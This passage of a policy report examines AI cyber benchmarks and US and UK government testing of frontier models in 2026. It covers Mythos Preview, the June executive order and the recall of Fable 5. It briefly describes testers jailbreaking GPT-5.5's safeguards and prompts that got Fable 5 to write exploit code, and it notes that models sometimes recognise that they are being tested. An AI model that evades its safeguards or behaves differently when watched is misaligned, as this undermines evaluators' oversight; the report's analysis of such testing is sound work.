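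Time limits have a similar effect. ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 real flaws, tests whether a model can use a flaw to run code of its choice. According to the May issue of Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, Mythos Preview succeeded 127 times with a two-hour limit and 204 times with a six-hour limit, and was still improving when time ran out. Claude Opus 4.6 levelled off at about 15 successes in the first half-hour. A two-hour test would have missed more than a third of the successes Mythos Preview reached in six hours and understated its lead over Claude Opus 4.6.

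The choice of scaffold can change which model looks better. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o three attempts at each Cybench task. With the standard scaffold, both solved 17.5%. With a scaffold that gave them fuller control of a command line, Claude rose to 20% and GPT-4o fell to 10%. Testers who try only one scaffold may therefore miss a model's best performance. Attackers can also combine agents. Wang and colleagues ran four agents on GPT-4.1, which together solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly twice as many as the best one alone.

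### Why a model can be less dangerous than its score suggests

If a benchmark's answers were in the training data, a model may reproduce a solution that it could not have worked out. Zhang and colleagues describe a case from another team's benchmark, which used tasks from a student competition. Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 finals but scored zero on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. Memorization is an obvious explanation, though the 2023 tasks may simply have been harder.

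Wang and colleagues checked for this by comparing each model's results on flaws that became public before and after its training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 11.9% of the older flaws and 12.5% of the newer ones, while GPT-4.1 solved 9.7% and 5.6%. None of the four models checked showed a statistically significant difference, but the check was not very sensitive. GPT-4.1 solved 8 of the 142 newer tasks and would have solved about 14 at its success rate on the older ones. A gap of that size could be chance or a real effect.

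Nobody can repeat that check on the original tasks with the newest models, because the latest flaws in CyberGym became public in April 2025 and Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for Mythos 5.1. Testers therefore need new tasks. After GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, OpenAI worried about contamination and assembled 20 flaws from June to August 2026. Astra still ran its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did on these flaws, which suggests that memorization was not the main reason for its lead.

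Using live products solves only part of the problem. In one FrontierCyber challenge, GPT-5.6 Sol got its first lead from a fix the software's developers had published 55 minutes before the test began. The model reached the goal about four hours later, several days before the fixed version shipped. That skill is worrying, but it's different from discovering a flaw that nobody knew about.

Most benchmarks, like AISI's ranges, also leave out live defenders. Irregular mentions alarms and monitoring only as a possible addition to FrontierCyber. Irregular does test evasion in a separate set of short tasks, where progress has been much slower. GPT-5.5 averaged 54% on evasion and GPT-6 Astra averaged 52%, although GPT-6 Astra reached 100% in the other two areas those tasks cover.

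Testers sometimes also switch off a product's own protections. GPT-6 Astra broke into a browser component in FrontierCyber, but Irregular had disabled the sandbox, a barrier meant to contain such a break-in. A real attacker would normally need a second flaw to get past it. Irregular concluded that the model's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. In OpenAI's own expert-led assessment, however, the same model got through the defences of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. The results may differ because of the choice of targets or how the experts ran the tests, but either way Irregular's result does not establish the model's limit.

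How much the lack of defenders inflates a score depends on the target. Large companies may have staff who watch for intrusions around the clock. Meserole pointed out that small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government often have weak defences and outdated procedures. A test without defenders may be fairly realistic for them.

Isolated puzzles overstate how well a model can carry out a whole operation on its own. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 of Irregular's short tasks at least once, but its average success rate on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of long, multi-stage scenarios, was only 28%. GLM-5.2 often got through the early stages of a scenario but never finished one. The gap is partly arithmetic, since a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time and cannot retry would complete a ten-step chain only about 35% of the time.

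The gap is narrowing, since GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on the long scenarios. It also matters less when the model is working for a skilled person, who can link the stages and use the model only for the steps it does well. A puzzle score may therefore be a better measure of how much a model can help an expert than of what it can do unsupervised.

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which also makes all these results weaker evidence of how they would behave elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions readers about its own safety findings for this reason.

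### What benchmarks still offer

Despite these faults, benchmarks let different people repeat the same test on different models. Searches for new flaws are much harder to repeat because, as Irregular notes, their results also depend on timing, tools and luck. Once a flaw is public, finding it is no longer a clean test.

Some evidence also suggests that benchmark scores track practical skill. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search 431 current software projects for unknown flaws. GPT-4.1 found 7 and GPT-5 found 22. The models ranked in the same order on CyberGym when GPT-5 had a generous reasoning budget, though two models are too few to establish a general rule.

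Epoch AI included CyScenarioBench in its analysis after Irregular confirmed that results from different developers were comparable. In a later footnote on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Anthropic said that each developer's scores come from tasks unique to that developer. A comparison between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on that benchmark is therefore valid only if Irregular made the task sets equally hard. Public benchmarks avoid this problem because anyone can inspect the tasks. The Berkeley centre now runs an observatory that publishes continuing results on CyberGym, CyberGym-E2E and ExploitGym, according to the June issue of Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026).

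Meserole argued in his testimony that the hacking ability of the 2026 models followed long-term trends and should not have surprised anyone. In early 2025, a group of researchers predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos Preview later scored 93%. Meserole also traced a steady series of real discoveries, from one flaw an AI system found in a widely used database in 2024 to about 20 flaws Google's Big Sleep agent had found by August 2025.

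The forecast was good for ordinary programming, but Epoch AI got a different result for hacking when it combined about 15 benchmarks into a single index. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure the ability to exploit flaws. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws, because companies had also begun spending far more on looking for them.

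Meserole was right that the scores had been rising for a long time, but they were less useful for predicting timing. Epoch AI's central estimate was that a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would arrive in about November 2026, but Anthropic had one in April.

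## April and May 2026: Claude Mythos Preview and the case for testing before release

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers got a similar tool. Within a month the Trump administration, which had spent its first year removing rules on AI, was discussing a formal government review of new models.

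### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's main claim, made in its launch announcement *Project Glasswing* (2026), was that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Zero-day vulnerabilities are flaws that a program's own developers don't know about. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in video software for 16 years, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

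Mythos Preview was also much better than Claude Opus 4.6 at exploiting flaws, a separate skill from finding them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, repeated an experiment on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already repaired. Mythos Preview turned them into working exploits 181 times, while Opus 4.6 had done so twice in several hundred attempts. The test left out Firefox's sandbox and other defences, so these exploits would not have been enough to take over an ordinary user's computer.

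Anthropic's researchers also ran several models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model caused on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 got no higher than the third level, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached the top level, full control of the program, on ten fully updated targets. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning.

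Anthropic did not specifically train the model to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute its hacking ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, a government cannot limit its hacking tests to models built for security work.

Outsiders could check little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details. It published cryptographic fingerprints for some of the flaws. These would later let readers confirm that Anthropic had held particular documents in April, but they did not yet show what the documents contained.

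Anthropic said it limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because it had no safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous uses. It planned to try new safeguards first on a less capable model. The eleven launch partners included the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, and the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The others were Apple, Cisco, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage. OpenAI was preparing a similar limited release, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

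### AISI's tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

AISI soon published independent evidence from its capture-the-flag tasks and its two cyber ranges, "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower". Mythos Preview averaged a 73% success rate on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks over five runs, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI reported that no model had solved a task at that level before April 2025.

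AISI and CAISI both tested GPT-5.5 before OpenAI launched it in late April. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) summarises their findings. AISI published its own report a week later, which The Decoder describes in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The figures for the same model differ slightly between reports.

| Model | Expert puzzles, average success | "The Last Ones", attempts completed | "Cooling Tower" |
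|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 0 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.7% (OpenAI's card), 71.4% (AISI's report) | 1, 2 and 3 of 10 in successive reports | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 73%, later 68.6% | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Not reported | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Chance could easily explain the apparent steady improvement in GPT-5.5's three results on "The Last Ones". A model that always had a 20% chance of completing the range would finish it at most once in ten attempts about 38% of the time, and at least three times about 32% of the time. The puzzle scores are uncertain too. OpenAI gives GPT-5.5's score of 66.7% a margin of 15.9 percentage points either way, so AISI could not tell which of the two leading models was better at puzzles. Given five attempts at each expert puzzle, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of them at least once, compared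 with 71.4% for GPT-5.4.

AISI judged that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once it had access, much as it had said of Mythos Preview. The same caveats about absent defenders and token limits applied. AISI had told Mythos Preview to attack and given it network access, so it measured what the model could do under a person's direction and did not test whether it would attack on its own initiative.

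CAISI's findings on GPT-5.5 were less dramatic. The model beat earlier GPT models on a set of puzzles and a test of finding flaws, but experts who tried it by hand saw only a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI coding model. The two institutes used different methods and comparisons, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. But if a government relied on only one institute, its impression of how much had changed could have depended heavily on which one it chose.

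### The White House changes course

Soon after Anthropic's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and then-Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives to discuss what Mythos Preview could mean for banks, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Federal agencies also tried to get access to the model.

This was awkward for the administration. In February the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Ferren and Nguyen's Council on Foreign Relations commentaries, *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*. Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* that by early May the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies bypass the designation.

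The White House was also considering an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models. Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans, which included a working group of officials and technology executives to design the process. Some officials wanted the government to get models first but have no power to block their release. According to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, went further on 6 May, saying that companies should release models that might create vulnerabilities only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug". The technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted, and the order President Trump signed on 2 June created a voluntary scheme.

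Mythos Preview sped up this change, but some of the work had begun earlier. A source told Axios that a separate plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI used by federal, state and local governments was in progress before the model's release (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026). CAISI's new agreements with developers also fulfilled a pledge the administration made in July 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

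### CAISI's agreements of 5 May

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements provide for joint research and for government evaluation of models before and after public release. CAISI also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so all five companies now had testing arrangements with the US government. Microsoft signed a similar agreement with the UK's AISI.

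CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That total doesn't separate tests done before release from later ones. CAISI had also evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), so the total should not be read as a count of pre-release tests of US companies' models.

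Developers often weaken or remove the safeguards on models they give CAISI, so that refusals don't hide what the models can do. For GPT-5.5, CAISI received a version close to the launch model and one that refused less often. Its experts switched to the second version when the first refused.

The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Experts from across the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes to work on AI and national security.

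On 11 May, the Commerce Department's link to the announcement of the agreements stopped working, and it later redirected to CAISI's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The text is still on NIST's website.

### Time to repair software

Most supporters of testing before release want to give defenders a head start by letting software makers use a powerful model before the public can, so they can find and fix flaws before attackers use the model to exploit them. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, thought this approach made sense for critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*.

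Because a government test doesn't repair anything by itself, its benefit comes from delaying general release and giving defenders access in the meantime. Anthropic did both without a government scheme, so its experience is the best available evidence on how much a head start helps.

Mythos Preview helped most when organisations were repairing their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May. Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, moved more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. Some asked the company to slow down because they needed more time.

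Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch. That average can include only flaws already patched, so the final average is likely to be higher. It was also early to judge, since the software industry usually allows 90 days before making a flaw public.

But progress still looked slow in September. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, found that Anthropic's public records listed 202 fixes for 26,153 findings, or 0.8%. Anthropic's own dashboard gave 421 fixes, which would still be only 1.6%. These percentages probably understate progress on the worst flaws, because the total includes minor flaws and findings that nobody had checked. The main delay was that people had to confirm each finding before it went to a maintainer, and Anthropic had sent maintainers fewer than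 10% of the findings.

A patch protects only the systems that install it. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) explains that a patch can increase the danger to the rest, because attackers can study it to locate the flaw. Ferren points out that school districts and water treatment plants often struggle to apply patches, and that many are more exposed through basic security lapses than through any flaw an AI might discover.

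All this makes the June order's 30-day limit look short. A draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry had wanted 14. *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast-Lane* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports early access, questioned whether 30 days was enough. More than six weeks after Anthropic's first partners began using Mythos Preview, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 reported open-source flaws.

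One reasonable reply is that the order's 30 days come before a developer gives the model to other trusted partners, so defenders may get more time if the developer then waits before releasing it generally. Another is that a short period could be enough to fix the most dangerous flaws if testers find them quickly.

Delaying release also holds back defenders. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would get access, including power, water and healthcare providers, bringing the total to around 200. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools. Nearly all of them had to wait, although Anthropic widened access again in August.

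Defenders without access to Mythos Preview could still do a lot with public models. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview found just one low-severity flaw in curl, a heavily audited software library that other AI tools had already checked. If the model's clearest advance was in exploiting flaws, as Epoch AI concluded, an immediate general release would have helped attackers more than defenders. It would still have helped defenders somewhat, because a model that can write a working exploit can also help them confirm which reported flaws are real.

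Another objection is that rivals may release similar models anyway. OpenAI published GPT-5.5's system card 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and made GPT-5.5 widely available while Anthropic was still restricting access to its own model. Mythos Preview was clearly ahead at exploiting flaws in Epoch AI's later comparison, so the lead was probably longer than AISI's early results suggested. Even so, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without adequate safeguards. Ferren adds that researchers had already used open-weight systems to reproduce some of Mythos Preview's reasoning about flaws.

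One company's restraint therefore gains only limited time. An arrangement covering all the leading US developers could gain more, but it would not bind foreign ones. Restricted access can also fail. The Foundation for American Innovation says unauthorised users reportedly reached Mythos Preview through an outside vendor's systems.

### Independent knowledge for the government

In April US officials were responding to Anthropic's timetable. The company had discussed the model's abilities with them, but it decided when to announce the model and which organisations could prepare. Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in AI evaluation, argues that private companies should not make that choice and that the US government has no permanent, independent ability to assess new models.

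CAISI's 40 evaluations make the last part of that claim hard to accept as stated. The government could test models, but it depended on developers to provide them. Nguyen makes the narrower point that only the laboratories can see what their newest models can do, so officials need access before they can judge the risk. Voluntary agreements provide that access as long as the companies cooperate.

Officials can use this knowledge even if they have no power to stop a release. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI urged organisations to install security updates, control access and keep detailed logs, and directed them to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre for help.

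AISI's measurements suggest that officials would have had difficulty planning from the trend in hacking ability instead of examining each new model, although Meserole's testimony that the trend was a long one raises some doubt about the need for testing. AISI's estimate of the doubling time for the length of hacking tasks fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The later estimate implies nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of faster progress.

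Meserole's argument is stronger against treating Mythos Preview as a unique turning point. The next model with similar puzzle scores arrived in about two weeks, and a later version of Mythos Preview did better than the first. Gradual progress weakens the case for an emergency response to one model, but it is a reason to test frontier models regularly, as CAISI's agreements allow.

### Checking what developers claim

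A developer can benefit from exaggerating a model's abilities, because a frightening announcement also advertises the model. It can also benefit from playing down risks that might delay a release. The security expert Bruce Schneier suspected exaggeration. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he called the project "a fantastic PR move", said Mythos Preview was no better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details.

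Independent tests settled part of this dispute. AISI found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack that no earlier model had finished, which supports Anthropic's claims about exploiting flaws. The tests are much weaker evidence of how well the model finds unknown flaws in real software, and on that question the curl result gives Schneier some support.

Anthropic's severity ratings also look less certain when other people check them. Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. But Garrity found that, among findings software maintainers had also rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The two checks covered different sets of findings, so the contractors were not necessarily wrong about theirs.

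AISI's work on GPT-5.5 is probably the clearest example of an outside test finding a flaw the developer needed to fix. OpenAI described the model's safeguards as its strongest to date. According to The Decoder, AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its restrictions) that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. A configuration problem prevented AISI from confirming that the final version worked, and OpenAI released the model without that confirmation.

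The companies being tested also control access to their models. An expert quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said outside evaluators told to test a company's private model "have to stay on their good side", and blamed this dependence for short testing periods and limited access. Government institutes have more standing than private evaluators, but under a voluntary agreement they also need the developer's continued cooperation.

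### Access to classified expertise

How dangerous a model is depends partly on what attackers want and what they can already do. Ferren suggests that ransomware gangs may still find it cheaper to buy stolen passwords than to develop AI-driven attacks, and that Chinese state hackers already get into poorly defended infrastructure easily. Officials can't tell from a high benchmark score whether such groups would gain much from a new model, but intelligence agencies may have evidence that shows this.

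Nguyen argues that AI laboratories tend to see catastrophic risks everywhere but have little national security experience to help them decide which ones need action. Security officials, Nguyen says, have that experience but often lack the technical knowledge to tell a new threat from a familiar one. Joint testing could help both, which supports having specialists work with developers more than it supports a secret test whose results developers never see.

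The public has little evidence of how much classified expertise has improved the tests. CAISI's hacking results for GPT-5.5 appeared as a short summary in OpenAI's system card, while AISI published scores and limitations that outsiders could examine. The government may also have too few specialists. Ferren notes that the government had cut its cybersecurity workforce substantially since early 2025, and Nguyen warns that defining covered models too broadly would overwhelm the few people able to evaluate them.

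## June and July 2026: the US executive order and the first reviews

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave agencies 60 days to build the classified benchmark and the voluntary framework. The administration acted on new models well before that deadline. Ten days after the signing, it used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, and about two weeks later it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

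### Section 3 of the order, step by step

Most of the order concerns the defence of government networks and critical infrastructure. Section 3, which covers frontier models, is only a few hundred words long. It assigns the work to the Treasury, the Defense Department (which the order calls the Department of War) acting through the NSA director, and Homeland Security acting through the director of CISA. They must consult the president's assistant for science and technology, the Commerce Secretary (acting through the director of NIST), and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House.

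Their first task is to build a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. They share these assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see its own result. The order's closing section also rules out any right that a company could enforce in court.

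Under the order, the NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science assistant, the CISA director and others in the Defense Department. The Treasury and Commerce secretaries help build the process but are not on this shorter list.

The order doesn't make entirely clear what the director determines. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) takes this to be which AI systems meet the threshold. Senator Ted Budd, in his *CAISI Letter* (2026) to two White House officials, took it to be when the government should share its assessments. The sentence about the director comes right after the wording on the threshold, so the most natural reading is that the director sets the threshold and decides which models meet it.

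The departments' second task is to design the voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property and against insider leaks. The developer can also work with officials to choose which trusted partners get the model early.

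Under its final clause, nothing in section 3 of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Defense One overstated this clause by describing it as forbidding agencies to impose such requirements. The clause stops agencies from citing section 3 as a licensing power, but it does not affect their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. The Commerce Department used one of those powers on 12 June.

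The scheme is more voluntary before a model's release than after it. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* cites Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, as writing that a company can decline the programme but not the NSA's label. Koopman is right about models already on sale, because the NSA can test those like any other customer. For an unreleased model, the agency needs the developer's help, so a company that stays out of the programme also avoids the label until launch. The order attaches no duty to the label, although customers and investors might react to it.

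### Two details that news reports often get wrong

Under the order, the government gets a model up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners". Several outlets incorrectly reported the period as up to 30 days before public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes it correctly.

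If a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the order allows the government's access to begin on 1 September, 61 days before public release. Under the common misreading, which counts the 30 days back from public release, access would begin on 2 October, when the partners already had the model. The order sets 30 days as a maximum and sets no minimum, so a developer that offered access for one week would still comply. The order also does not fix any interval between release to partners and public release.

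The order doesn't distinguish between closed and open-weight models, and its text doesn't mention either kind or model weights. A model qualifies by its hacking ability, and a developer of open-weight models could volunteer one on the same terms as any other developer. The August framework introduced the restriction to closed models.

### What changed from the drafts

President Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was to begin, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, had phoned the president that morning. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of the US lead over China.

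That draft leaked, and Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces it in full. The draft's Section 3 is almost word for word the same as the one Trump signed twelve days later. The main change is that the government's maximum period of access fell from 90 days to 30. The signed order also names the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, where the draft named only the director. The licensing clause, which Defense One presented as new, was already in the draft.

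Bigger changes had come earlier. Officials had considered requiring developers to give the government early access, and some had wanted to make review a condition of winning government contracts, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*. Neither idea was in the May draft. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other allies of the president urged him to make testing mandatory.

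According to Gizmodo, Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating and that a voluntary review could slow them down or become compulsory. After the signing, Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. That is plausible if a developer hands over a nearly finished model while preparing for launch, but the shorter period doesn't help much if officials find a problem and want more time.

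Another argument for the cut was that it would reduce the testers' workload. Neil Chilson, the Abundance Institute's head of AI policy, noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. If the government had kept each for 90 days, its testers would have had about six models at any time, compared with about two under a 30-day limit. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who thought the 90-day version was worth its drawbacks, conceded that CAISI might not have the resources to test that many models at once.

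They worried mainly about what would happen without an order. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, had called the alternative "opaque and essentially lawless", with the government getting access through back channels and settling the terms case by case. The signed order was supposed to replace that arrangement, but nothing was in place for its first two months.

### The NSA or CAISI?

The order does not mention CAISI, although CAISI has testing agreements with the leading developers. CAISI can formally take part in the process only through the director of NIST, whom the three departments must consult. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that officials had told CAISI to take down its May announcement of those agreements while the White House worked on the order.

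The omission followed a struggle inside the administration that one person involved called a "knife fight", as Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku reported in *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*. National security aides wanted intelligence agencies to have a bigger role in evaluating models, and Commerce officials resisted. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director had proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. The order's choice of the NSA was a victory for the security side, but a smaller one than the proposed centre would have been.

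The main argument for the NSA is its expertise. Its staff attack and defend computer networks, and they can see intelligence on foreign hackers that benchmark scores don't reflect. Supporters of the security agencies also argued that a model able to find and exploit flaws on its own is a national security matter from the start, and that its review shouldn't wait for a standards body.

Commerce officials replied that companies would be less willing to volunteer their models to intelligence agencies. They also warned that other countries would see the tests as a tool of American power. This matters for closed models sold worldwide, because foreign customers may wonder what an intelligence agency learned during its 30 days with a model and whether the developer has fixed any flaws it found.

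On the day the order was signed, OpenAI supported having a civilian agency do the testing. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress make CAISI permanent and, once CAISI has enough staff, require the most capable models to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend changes but could not block a release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

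The company was more supportive of the order in public than this suggests, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the order "gets the balance right". But OpenAI's Chris Lehane planned to press the president to give CAISI the job, citing its "sophisticated testing", according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). Lehane also asked, "When do you hit the capability threshold?" and hoped that the talks would produce some criteria.

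OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, because it had worked with CAISI since 2024 and was proposing an evaluator that could not stop it from selling a model. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Anthropic published a different plan eight days later, modelled on how the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft, that would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

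Still, the two sides were closer than their quarrel suggested. OpenAI concedes in its own plan that CAISI needs access to classified computing and to staff and data from the security agencies. Budd, a Republican, called the NSA's expertise "critical" and asked the White House to let the two bodies work together. He wrote his letter in response to a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Publication may be the most important practical difference between the testers, because CAISI had a record of publishing its evaluations, including some that exposed weaknesses in Chinese models, while the NSA's benchmark is secret by design.

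Funding and staffing are problems no matter who leads. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves the division of technical work unclear. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, argues in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that the administration's "gutting of agencies" undermines trust in its ability to oversee AI risks at all.

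When the first reviews came, CAISI did the testing that is publicly known.

| Model | Reason given | Dates | Known changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A way round Fable 5's safeguards | Export controls from 12 to 30 June | A new filter and new commitments to the government |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | "Mythos-like" ability | Limited preview from 26 June, general release on 9 July | "Many changes", according to Altman |
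| Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Google cited the model's use for both attack and defence | Announced on 21 July, length of government access not public | None reported |

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: recalled three days after launch

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

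At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either model. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Export controls normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, but sharing it with a foreigner inside the country can also count as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

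The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, reports that Amazon's findings raised concern in the White House about China's access to the model.

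Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. It ran the same tasks on other models and found that several, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave users nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, and treating such a finding as grounds for recall would stop nearly every new release, as the company complained.

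This is strong evidence about the examples in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about everything else the technique might have unlocked. It also comes from the company with the most to lose, and the government published no technical case of its own to compare it with.

Others suspected a political motive. President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, and several of his advisers had publicly attacked the company. Ball could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by repeatedly describing its product as a munition, a description it should have expected a government to believe. The timing fits either a political motive or a security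 concern. The nationality restriction fits a fear of foreign access better than a wish to punish Anthropic, though it would be a strange way to deal with a faulty safeguard, because an American criminal could use the same jailbreak.

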